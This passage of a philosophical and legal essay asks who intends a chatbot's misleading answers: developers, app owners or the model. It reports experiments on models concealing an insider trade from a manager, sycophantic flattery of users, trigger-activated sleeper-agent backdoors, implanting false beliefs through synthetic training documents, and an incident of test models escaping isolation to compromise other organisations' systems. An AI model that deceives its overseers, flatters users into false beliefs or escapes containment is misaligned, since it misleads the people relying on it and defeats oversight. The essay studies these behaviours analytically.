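People's private wishes may never have mattered much in law. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, argues that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that courts have always been willing to infer, impute or even invent it. In the American case of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), for example, Zehmer signed an agreement to sell a farm and later said it was a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably appeared serious. Gervais and Nay similarly think it matters little whether a machine's intentionality is original or derived, since the law already works with the derived intent of companies.

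Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server while the researchers introduced missing files, permission errors and other faults. In 50 trials it often changed its approach and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times, one instructed to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. The agents always reached agreement, and they invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

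In the law of agency, a principal is generally bound by an agent's misrepresentations if they fall within the agent's authority. A company that used an AI negotiator might therefore have to answer for a budget the system invented, even if nobody told it to invent one. Gervais and Nay think this is right, because whoever delegates a decision should bear the risk of how the agent makes it. They do not want to make AI systems legal persons or blame them for crimes, so the legal consequences fall on people and companies.

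They propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional:

- how much initiative the system takes without human control
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard it is to explain what it did
- how risky the setting is, or how vulnerable its users are

The list mixes evidence of intention with reasons for imposing liability. Initiative and persistence are evidence about the system's aims, and count against premise 2 if they are strong enough. A design that invites reliance can be evidence about the developers' aims. If nobody can explain a system's behaviour, or if its users are children, that is a reason to make it easier for injured people to win, but it doesn't make the system more likely to have been built to deceive. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the factors do not establish intent "metaphysically",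 and that the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil case and unintentional in a criminal one.

Some legal definitions of intent are broader than ours. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit on it. The court held that he had the intent needed for battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, whether or not he wanted to hurt her. By this standard, the knowing designer, who expects flattery but does not aim at it, would also intend it.

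Gervais and Nay contrast their view with that of Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. Ayres and Balkin say the law has two main ways to deal with something that has no intentions. It can ascribe an intention to it, or it can ignore intention and require people to behave reasonably. Under the second approach, our user could recover the money without proving what anyone at the company was thinking.

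### Liability without intent

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how the law can attribute a chatbot's false statement to a company. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline did not give it to people who had already travelled, as another page on its website explained. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied after travelling, and the airline refused him the reduction.

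Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue and careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether anyone at Air Canada wanted to mislead passengers. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

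Our user would have a harder case than the Air Canada customer, who asked a chatbot on the airline's own website about the airline's own fares. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot might deny that it owes users a duty of care over their business plans, or argue that nobody should rely on a chatbot that comes with a warning about mistakes. But the user would not need to prove that the developer meant to deceive.

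Product liability can also depend on a product's design instead of anyone's intention. Gervais and Nay discuss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot. She claimed that the company had designed a product with foreseeable dangers and too few safeguards, not that anyone intended the harm. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed the main claims to proceed, without deciding whether they were true.

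US consumer law can treat conduct as "deceptive" even if nobody intended to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission considers a claim or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. A company can break this rule while sincerely believing its own advertisement. On our definition, that company has not deceived anyone, because it never intended to create a false belief.

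### The states' suits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful, and also that it falsely presented ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. California sued in November over "deceptive safety claims", according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

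The eight states also allege that OpenAI deliberately designed its models to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. They cite as evidence the sycophancy of some of the models and the way the models imitate human emotion. They also say whistleblowers show that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. These are allegations in recently filed suits, not court findings.

Before the states sued, OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's flattery on a combination of training changes, and it defended return visits as a sign of usefulness.

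The states may not need to prove that the design was deliberate, because their main allegation concerns what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. They can try to show that those statements were misleading without showing that anyone intended the chatbot to give a particular answer. The requirements vary by state. Iowa's consumer fraud statute generally lets the attorney general seek an injunction or repayment for a false claim without proving intent to deceive. Idaho's statute applies to businesses that knew, or with due care should have known, what they were doing. Arizona reserves its civil penalties for "wilful" violations, but counts a violation as wilful if the business should have known that its conduct was of a prohibited kind, so the term could cover a designer who didn't realize this.

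If the states proved that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to build dependency, they would have shown an intention, but not necessarily an intention to deceive. Gervais and Nay argue that if developers program a chatbot to maximise the time people spend with it, and it does so by exploiting their emotional vulnerabilities, the harm is "the successful execution of the design goal". That may be enough for liability. But the developers wanted people to spend more time with the chatbot, and might not have wanted it to use the particular methods it learned in training. To show an intention to deceive, the states would need evidence that OpenAI meant users to believe something OpenAI itself did not believe, such as a false assurance that ChatGPT was safe.

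### Findings and stipulations

We can compare the rules by asking which of our five designers each would cover. Suppose a court would treat the chatbot's answer as the company's own statement and apply the test from *Quoine* outside contract law.

| Rule | What matters | Designers it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* | Knowing, or having reason to know, of the user's mistake and trying to exploit it | Malicious, mercenary |
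| Intent in US tort law | Aiming at the result, or being substantially certain of it | Malicious, mercenary, knowing |
| Systems intentionality | What the company's system does in practice | All five, unless the company proves a mistake |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Failing to take reasonable care | All five, if a reasonable designer would have checked |
| Deceptive practices | Being likely to mislead reasonable consumers | All five, and even a careful designer |

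The rules near the bottom make it easier to compensate our user, but liability under them is much weaker evidence of what the designers intended. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects to closing responsibility gaps with strict liability, which is liability without fault, because it would make people who are not fully responsible morally fully responsible in law, just so that somebody is. The reply suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI instead, which would pay injured patients without blaming anyone. Neither arrangement shows that the developers intended a misrepresentation.

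A trial can uncover real intentions even when the law doesn't require proof of them. The judge in *Quoine* heard Boonen's evidence about why he had chosen 10 bitcoins and found that he was mainly protecting his company. A similar inquiry into a chatbot could show why its developers chose a reward, what they knew about its effects, and whether they rejected a more honest version because users would learn the truth. Those findings would be relevant to premise 4 whether or not the company lost the case.

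## Provenance: telling a developer's aim from a model's own

Boonen's reasons could explain what B2C2's program did because he had written the price into it himself. When a trained model says something false, the objective behind it could have come from several sources. Suppose our user reached the chatbot through a business-coaching app whose owner had added the instruction "Always encourage the customer". The chatbot might have praised the bad plan because of that instruction, because of the developer's training, or because of an aim it arrived at by itself. The *provenance* of an objective that explains a system's behaviour is the objective's causal source.

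We can test the instruction by deleting it and asking again. If the praise stops, the instruction was at least part of the cause. If the praise continues, we can put the same question to versions of the model saved at different stages of training. We could then learn when the habit appeared, though not whether anyone wanted it. Tracing an objective to the model is harder, because we must first show that the false answer had an objective behind it.

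### Four ways to misread a false answer

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses two coins. One decides whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and won't admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, but the coins are independent, so the usefulness of hiding the trade has no effect on what the system says.

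Shkolnikov describes four mistakes researchers can make about such outputs and ran experiments on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B.

*Deferred commitment* is the mistake of treating a model's later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Shkolnikov showed models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and answer only "DONE", and later asked which they had chosen. Their answers ranged across all ten. The models could not have been remembering different choices, because the text before the final question was the same in every run and so put each model in the same state. When the prompt named option 8 as the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they can evidently report a secret choice when there is one.

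The models' explanations of their choices were no more reliable as evidence of their earlier reasons. If our user asks the chatbot why it praised the plan and it replies that it wanted to keep the user happy, that reply isn't reliable evidence of why it did so, because the chatbot may be making up a reason that fits what it has already said.

*Selection misattribution* is the mistake of assuming that a model favoured the answer it gave. Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so they sometimes give an unlikely answer. Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The models sometimes gave the false answer after assigning the true one a higher probability. The sampling settings allowed a false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, but about one in five answers in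 those cases was false. For the business plan, we would need to check the probabilities, or at least ask the same question many times.

A model can also favour a false answer for reasons unrelated to whether it misleads anyone, such as having the facts wrong. Shkolnikov calls the failure to rule this out *utility misattribution*. Finally, *emergence misattribution* is the mistake of seeing a model deceive someone in a new situation and concluding that it devised the strategy itself. The strategy may have come from its training or its prompt, just as a person who reads out a misleading script may not have written it.

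### Hiding an insider trade

Shkolnikov looked for the causes of concealment by adapting an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 played a stock trader. In Shkolnikov's version, the model plays Alpha, an automated trading system. A colleague tells Alpha about a merger that is not yet public, and Alpha buys shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement.

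Shkolnikov measured the models' preferences before they picked an answer. If P(D) is the probability of the deceptive answer and P(T) that of the truthful one, then

preference for concealment = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T))

For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.3 to the deceptive answer and 0.2 to the truthful one has a 60% preference for concealment.

In some prompts Amy already knew about the tip, and in others she knew only what Alpha reported to her. When she did not already know, and so could be misled, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, even though Alpha's answer had no effect on its profits.

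The effect depended heavily on the question's wording. When the concealing answer was "No", the effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When Amy asked something like "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?", so that the concealing answer was "Yes", it fell to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. We would not expect this of a model that was trying to conceal the truth from Amy, since either answer would conceal it equally well. A follow-up experiment also did not establish that the models were responding to how the report might change Amy's beliefs.

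Shkolnikov then told Alpha to maximise quarterly returns. If the models were pursuing that goal, the instruction should have made them conceal more when concealment protected the profits and less when it forfeited them. Instead, it increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points in the first case and 3 in the second, and Qwen's by 9 and 4. Perhaps the models associated profit-seeking traders with secrecy and were imitating them. But they had done poorly on questions that checked whether they understood which answer would cost money, so they may have been pursuing the goal badly.

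### Where did the strategy come from?

The last experiment compared three prompts. One gave the model only its role as Alpha. Another added the goal of preserving the gains from the trade and a rule that any report naming a non-public source would forfeit them. The longest prompt also told the model to tell Amy that the trade came from public analysis and not to mention the real source.

Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. It should have made little difference if the models could easily work out the tactic from the goal and the rule. When Shkolnikov let the models reason first and cut off their reasoning just before they committed to an answer, the gap was about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. Shkolnikov did not preregister this experiment and settled some of the analysis rules after data collection had begun, but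 the gaps are large.

In this setting, much of the concealment came from whoever wrote the prompt. The results don't show that models cannot devise such tactics. Some concealment remained when the prompt gave the model only a role, but we can't conclude that the model originated it, because it may have learned to conceal such things in pretraining. Shkolnikov concludes that evidence of a deceptive mechanism does not identify who originated its objective, and that no experiment has yet used deceptive behaviour to establish that a model has an objective of its own.

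A model's apparent aim can also come from the software around it. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their intended isolation and compromised other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Shkolnikov points out that the task prompt supplied the objective, and that a surrounding program kept calling the models until they met a stopping condition that people had set. The incident shows that the models were capable and hard to contain, but not that they had malicious aims of their own.

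However, tracing an objective to training does not show that the developers intended the misrepresentation. Pretraining text presumably contains many stories about employees who hide things from their managers, and nobody wrote them to mislead Amy. We would still have to ask why the developers trained the model as they did and whether they would have restored the falsehood if it had disappeared.

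Shkolnikov's standard for a model's own objective may also be too strict. If an objective that came from training or a prompt can never belong to the model, it is hard to see how a trained model could have one of its own. Shkolnikov allows that a Venus flytrap has biological objectives, but those came from natural selection. If they can still be the flytrap's own, we need a reason other than outside origin to deny that a model's objectives are its own.

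### Reflexes and strategies

We can ask how the model produces the falsehood instead of where an objective came from. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, because it can't stop looking like a stick. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by instinct. The paper calls this kind of deception *conditioned*, or reflexive, and includes learned habits in it. A poker player bluffs because of what the other players will believe, and only this kind of deception is *strategic*.

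Their example of a learned habit is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It might be trying to fool its owner, or it might just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

We could test our chatbot similarly. Suppose the user writes, as enthusiastically as before, that an accountant has shown the business will lose money on every customer. If the chatbot still calls the plan sound, its praise looks like a reflex triggered by enthusiasm. If it praises plans only when the user seems unaware of the problem, it may be choosing what to say for its effect on the user's beliefs. The user has to stay enthusiastic because a sycophantic chatbot would also change its answer if the user began to sound doubtful.

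Smith and colleagues think much of the deception that models learn from reward is probably reflexive. They discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The researchers deliberately rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues expect that it had picked up a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly, though it could have been planning to get past the monitor.

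The argument that the developer is the deceiver is stronger when a model's misrepresentation is a trained reflex than when it is a strategy. If the chatbot praises plans by reflex, it has no aim of misleading the user, so premise 2 holds. Any intention behind the praise must then belong to people, such as a company that rewarded false reassurance to keep its customers. If the chatbot instead works out what this user would believe and chooses its words accordingly, the developers may have given it a goal, but the chatbot itself found that a falsehood would serve that goal here. It is then difficult to deny that the model has an intention.

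A reflex does not guarantee that anyone else has an intention either. Our oblivious designer, who never thinks about flattery, could produce the same reflex as a company that wanted to misinform its customers.

Another possibility is that the model in the insider-trading experiments was only playing a part. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from an honesty test that cast it as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, with a security breach to hide from the president. Its reply included stage directions as well as a lie, and began "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". An actor who says false things on stage is not trying to fool the audience, and Gemini may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction. If so, whoever wrote the prompt supplied the falsehood but may not have wanted anyone to believe it.

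### Models that researchers train to deceive

Sometimes we know where a falsehood came from because researchers trained it into the model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that the behaviour survived later safety training. For AuditBench, a collection of models for testing detection methods, researchers wrote artificial examples of hidden behaviours and trained models on them. Smith and colleagues mention a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice.

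The researchers chose the falsehoods for these models, as a company does if it trains a model to give the official account of a censored event. But the researchers were not deceivers, because they did not want any real Alice to believe the wrong answers. A company that used the same training to mislead its customers would be a deceiver. We can learn from a falsehood's provenance who chose it, but we also need to know what effect they wanted it to have.

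The researchers' choice also doesn't settle how the model produces the falsehood. Smith and colleagues think the Alice model is probably carrying out a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. They add that such training might conceivably teach a model a deceptive strategy, since narrow training sometimes changes a model's behaviour much more widely than its trainers expect. In that case, a lie the model told outside its training examples would clearly come from the training, but the researchers would not have intended it.

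Training can also change what a model represents as true. A model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger might still represent that answer as false, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. In the second case, its answer is a mistake rather than a misrepresentation. Smith and colleagues note that researchers have tried to implant false beliefs in models by training them on documents that treat a falsehood as fact. This works for only some falsehoods, and less reliably for implausible ones. Researchers therefore have to test what a model represents even when they wrote all the training examples.

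### Can an aim from outside be the model's own?

So far, showing that an aim came from the developers has seemed to count against it being the model's own. In work on free will, philosophers have tested this assumption on people, using stories about manipulation.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, quotes Derk Pereboom's best-known story, in which neuroscientists can alter Professor Plum's brain by remote control. Just before Plum considers what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning so selfish that he decides to kill White. He would not have done it without their intervention. Most people feel that Plum is not responsible for the killing.

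Pereboom then changes the story in steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes. In the second version, the manipulators program Plum long in advance and he lives an apparently normal life. In the third, a strict upbringing makes him selfish. In the fourth, he grows up normally in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between the cases and concludes that nobody in such a world is responsible for what they do.

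In an example from Alfred Mele, psychologists erase the values of Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, while she sleeps, and replace them with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people. When she wakes, she is surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, but the desire fits her new values, so she makes a plan and carries it out. Chuck worked to become the way he is, and many people would hold him responsible for his murders but not Sally for hers.

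Simon Courtenage (2023) applies this kind of reasoning to machines in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, which argues that designers who fix a machine's beliefs and desires relate to it as covert manipulators relate to their victims. The machine acts on desires that other people chose for it. Randomness in its choices makes no difference, because the designers built that in too. The argument doesn't apply to companies, which also have designers, because their members can bring in values from outside the design.

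However, these arguments concern responsibility, and premise 2 concerns intention. Plum intends to kill White, and Sally plans the murder she commits. If these manipulated agents were not acting intentionally, nobody would be tempted to blame them, and the stories would lose their interest. Courtenage still calls machines intentional agents, too. If the argument works, it shows that we should not blame a chatbot for misleading our user, but the chatbot might still have intended to mislead them.

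Buckareff disagrees about Plum in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that the neuroscientists' activity becomes part of the process that leads to the killing, so the process is not an exercise of Plum's own intentional agency. This could rescue premise 2 if developers controlled a chatbot during its conversations, as the neuroscientists control Plum. But developers normally finish training a chatbot beforehand, which is closer to programming Plum long in advance.

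### Upbringing

Parents and teachers also give people aims they did not choose. If a father teaches his daughter to cheat customers and she grows up to do so, she intends to cheat them, whatever we think about her share of the blame. A defender of premise 2 has to explain why training a model is different.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä offer an explanation in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, though again they are writing about responsibility. They describe a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years he doubts those values, gives them up and becomes a peace activist. They argue that a robot can't do this. It can learn, but something has to motivate the learning, such as a reward function that engineers have given it, and the robot can't get rid of that.

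This doesn't describe our chatbot well. The reward formula scored its answers during training, but the chatbot doesn't need to consult the formula or want a high score when it talks to users. Smith and colleagues compare the idea that models aim to do well in training with the idea that animals aim to spread their genes. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but animals don't think about doing so. The chatbot keeps whatever habits or goals training produced. It probably can't remove those by itself either, so Hakli and Mäkelä could restate their argument in terms of them.

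Mele's own view is surprisingly favourable to machines. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, holds that manipulation excuses people like Sally because it suddenly replaces values they already had and were responsible for having. A chatbot has no earlier values to lose. Mele also imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs, desires and values. If such a being is possible and can give up her values, their origin doesn't prevent them from being her own. By this standard, the important question about a model is what it can do with its aims.

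Harry Frankfurt went further and held that where a character came from is irrelevant to responsibility. He argued that manipulators who give someone a new character have created a person who is responsible for acting on it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. Courtenage resists this for today's machines but concedes that a sufficiently general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, much as we can be free despite our teachers' influence. Nobody has said how general the design would have to be, though "Be helpful" is a much more general instruction than those most machines have followed.

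### When the developer and the model both intend the falsehood

If an aim from outside can also be the model's own, finding that the developers intended a falsehood does not rule out that the model intended it too. De Marco and Cyr report a similar worry about the manipulation stories, that we may excuse the victim only because we so readily blame the manipulator, although both could be to blame.

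Suppose our company wants customers with doomed plans to keep believing in them, and rewards its chatbot when customers renew their subscriptions. The chatbot keeps notes on each customer and learns that our user distrusts lavish praise, so it criticises the plan's logo and opening hours before calling the plan sound. When the user asks about costs, it steers the conversation back to the logo. By Bratman's tests, the chatbot seems to intend the user's false belief, because it looks for ways to produce that belief and tries another when one fails. The company intends it too, under the general description of reassuring customers whose plans are bad. Similarly, in the laudanum case, a nurse who had known what was in the bottle and wanted the baby dead would have been a second murderer, not an innocent agent.

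We therefore have to ask separately whether the developers aimed at the falsehood and whether the model chose it strategically:

| | Developers aimed at the falsehood | Developers did not aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model produces it by reflex** | The developers intend it | Neither intends it |
| **The model chooses it to mislead the user** | Both intend it | Only the model intends it |

In our original example, the designer who never thought about flattery and the chatbot that flatters by habit belong in the top right. The bottom right resembles another case that De Marco and Cyr discuss, in which an electromagnetic storm gives a kind woman the values of a killer. She then decides to kill her neighbour, and nobody else intended the killing. Similarly, developers who want only satisfied customers could accidentally produce a model that misleads people on purpose. If the app's owner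 instructed the model to mislead customers, the owner would be another intender in any of the four cases.

Premise 2 is false in the bottom row's case, but the developers may still have deceived the user. If they intended the user to believe something false, and their training produced that belief as they intended, then they deceived the user whether or not the model was also trying to.

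## Who deceives whom: the user, the model or the laboratory itself

Premise 5 of the argument for the developer as deceiver is that the intender is not the party deceived. The conclusion is that this is deception by the developer and not self-deception by the model. But deception by the developer doesn't rule out self-deception by the model. A doctor who lies to a patient's family about an illness has deceived the family, but the patient may also be self-deceived about it. To know whether a model has deceived itself, we have to ask who knows the truth, who intends the falsehood and who ends up believing it.

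### A user misled through a model that holds the truth

Suppose the mercenary designer, who wants to keep customers whose plans are doomed, trained the chatbot that praises our user's plan. The model contains the truth about the plan, the designer intends to deceive, and the user ends up with the false belief. Premise 5 is then true, and the designer has deceived the user.

The model has not deceived itself, because it has no false belief about the plan. This does not depend on the designer's intention, since it would be equally true if the oblivious designer had trained the model and nobody had intended anything.

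Some philosophers would object that self-deceivers need not believe the falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and rushes off when her teacher tries to talk to her. On Robert Audi's view, people like Ellen unconsciously know the truth and sincerely avow the falsehood without believing it. Our chatbot also represents one thing and says another, but unlike Ellen it hides nothing from itself, and it is unclear what would make its avowal sincere. Audi's critics reply that people who believe the truth and merely say the opposite hardly seem deceived, and this reply is even more convincing for the chatbot.

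### A model misled by its developer

Suppose our company instead trains its model on thousands of invented articles about firms that lost money on every customer until growth made them profitable. If the model comes to represent such plans as sound, its praise for our user's plan is false but no longer a misrepresentation. The company knows such plans are unsound, but the model and the user both believe otherwise.

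Researchers already implant false beliefs this way to test AI systems. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about each of 24 false facts, mixed with the same number of ordinary web texts. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To see whether the model believed these facts or only repeated them, they tested whether it used them in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it stood by them when challenged. They also checked whether its internal representations of them resembled those of true statements.

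The plausible falsehoods held up well in all three tests. Even when the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, it mostly kept to what it had learned from the documents. A model given the falsehood only in its prompt used it in tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Blatant falsehoods held up less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Our company's invented articles might work quite well, since many people already find it plausible that growth cures losses.

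Training can also change what a model says without changing what it represents. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) compared the two outcomes using 12 facts that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B clearly represented as true, such as that Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union. For each fact, the model wrote two sets of false answers to requests such as one for pub-quiz questions about Britain and the EU. For the *instructed* set, the researchers told it to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the *immersive* set, they described a world in which the falsehood was true and told the model that it knew this. They then removed the instructions and trained a separate copy of the model on each set of questions and answers.

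Both kinds of training taught the copies to state the falsehood. But on a truth probe, the false claim scored higher than the true one in most copies trained on immersive answers, while the true claim tended to score higher in copies trained on instructed answers. The researchers also asked questions unrelated to the facts and counted misaligned (broadly harmful) answers. The immersive copies gave fewer of these for 11 of the 12 facts. Within each kind of training, copies tended to give more misaligned answers when the true claim scored further above the false one. The correlation was 0.96 for instructed training and 0.80 for immersive training, excluding one unusual fact about Pluto.

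Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that a model becomes misaligned because it asserts what it does not believe. A correlation across a dozen facts cannot establish this, but it suggests that changing what a model believes has different effects from changing what it says. Which of the two has changed may still depend on how we measure belief. In a related experiment, the same researchers trained models on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The models still preferred the true answers in multiple-choice tests, although a truth probe was now worse at distinguishing true answers from the kind of wrong answers the models had learned.

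Light training often changes only the output. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, using 300 examples for each. It then probed the model's internal representations on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Falsehoods that the figures would have believed rose by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. With more intensive character training, they rose by 0.12, but the model defended them 62% of the time. A model can evidently become much more likely to defend a claim while its internal representation of that claim changes only slightly.

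Rewarding a model for its behaviour makes that behaviour an even less reliable guide to what it believes. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to accept whatever false fact they put in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about facts not used in this training, its "belief rate" rose from 9% to 86%. They then rewarded it for acting on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. The rate rose further, but a model could earn this reward by hiding its doubts, and they acknowledge that this makes such tests harder to trust. So they also decoded the model's internal states, looking for words such as "false" and "wrong", and found no sign that it was privately rejecting the facts.

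If our company's articles change only the model's output, the company again misleads the user through a model that believes the truth. If they change what the model believes, the company has deceived both the model and the user. Someone who defends premise 2 by denying that the model has a mind would say that the company has deceived only the user, by tampering with an instrument, as a car dealer deceives a buyer by setting the fuel gauge to read full.

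In neither case has the model deceived itself. Griffioen (2010), in *The irrational project*, discusses the view that people we call self-deceived are really under an outside influence, such as brainwashing or indoctrination, and could not have avoided the false belief. Griffioen notes that "self-deceived" is a misleading description of anyone to whom this has happened. It would be just as misleading for a model whose developer filled its training text with forgeries.

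A company might prefer to deceive its model because deception is harder to detect when the model believes what it says. Von Hippel and Trivers propose that people evolved to deceive themselves because those who believe their own falsehoods give fewer signs of lying. Similarly, a probe that tests whether a chatbot believes what it says would find no conflict if the chatbot believed its own flattery.

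### The false diary

In the Qwen experiment, the model wrote the false answers, the researchers deleted the instructions that explained them, and a later version learned from them. This is much like the official who plants false entries in their own diary and later believes them. The official counts as self-deceived because the same person forms the plan and falls for it. If the official had forged a colleague's diary, that would be ordinary deception.

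A developer and a model are more like the official and the colleague, because the developer does not turn into the model and still knows the truth after the model has lost it. A more promising comparison treats the official as an earlier version of the model, and the official a year later as the version that comes out of training. That comparison requires the plan to be the earlier version's own. Qwen wrote its false answers because researchers told it to, so it resembles an official who writes the diary at a superior's dictation and then forgets doing so. In that case, the superior has deceived the official.

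The model deceived itself only if the earlier version wrote false answers in order to make the later one believe them. A model that knew its answers would become training data could in principle do this, perhaps even while its developer hoped for the same result.

Neil Levy raises a different objection to cases like the diary, that they often lack the tension of ordinary self-deception. The official has forgotten everything and is quite comfortable. Most of the Qwen copies trained on immersive answers are similar, since they represent the falsehood as true and show less sign of conflict. Where a copy still represents the truth more strongly than the falsehood after instructed training, it has a conflict but no clear false belief. An ordinary self-deceiver seems to have some conflict and some false belief.

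### A laboratory that misleads itself

Premise 5 would be false if the laboratory deceived itself. "The company is deceiving itself" can mean that many of its employees are each self-deceived about the same thing, or that the company as a whole is. Trivers gives NASA as an example of the second. The agency had strong incentives to think the rubber seals on the space shuttle's boosters were safe. Its safety unit mishandled data suggesting they were unsafe at certain temperatures, and decision-makers were biased against the people who disagreed. NASA kept believing the risk was small, and the seals eventually led to the loss of the *Challenger*.

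A laboratory could similarly deceive itself about its chatbot. Suppose our company badly wants high ratings to mean good advice, so its managers dismiss a tester's warnings and keep believing the chatbot is candid. The GPT-4o update partly fits this pattern because OpenAI wanted users to return and trusted their reactions over its testers' unease. But OpenAI deceived itself only if wanting users to return distorted how it read the evidence, and the public record does not show that.

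A company that had deceived itself in this way would have a defence against the charge of deceiving users. It would believe its chatbot gives good advice, so it would not intend users to believe something it did not believe itself, though it might still be negligent.

So far, the model's only role has been as the thing the laboratory is mistaken about. Its role would be larger if the two formed a single agent. One part of that agent would then contain the truth about our user's plan, just as some of NASA's staff knew the truth about the seals. The Institute for Ethics in AI's July 2025 workshop in Oxford, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, listed among its discussion questions whether AI systems could be members of group agents.

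Margaret Gilbert's account requires joint commitment. A chatbot can print "I accept the company's policy", but if it has no intentions, it has not committed to anything. Schwengerer (2024) adds that a group knows its own attitudes only if its operative members jointly accept that it has them. A customer-service chatbot is not an operative member because it has no authority to decide such matters.

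*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) sets weaker conditions. It argues that people and machines can form a collective agent without shared consciousness if their goals are aligned, their abilities complement each other and they interact reliably over time. One of its examples is a doctor working with a diagnostic system. To exclude ordinary tools, the paper also requires that the machine help constitute the group's thinking and not just serve it as an instrument. Our chatbot fails this test because the company doesn't rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook, so the truth the chatbot holds does not become the company's.

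The chatbot would have a better claim to membership if it did a job inside the company. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox expects AI agents to take over roles such as quality inspector. If our company replaced its tester with a copy of the model, and the managers explained away the copy's reports that the chatbot overpraises business plans, the copy would be in much the same position as NASA's dissenters.

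Storrs-Fox argues that current AI systems cannot grasp moral matters, so a mixed group is culpable for an action only if its human members play an appropriate role in bringing it about. In our example they do, because the managers dismissed the reports. Storrs-Fox also points out that the humans may not form a group of their own that we could blame instead. Similarly, a company's left-handed employees are not an agent, since they have no goals or actions apart from those of the other employees.

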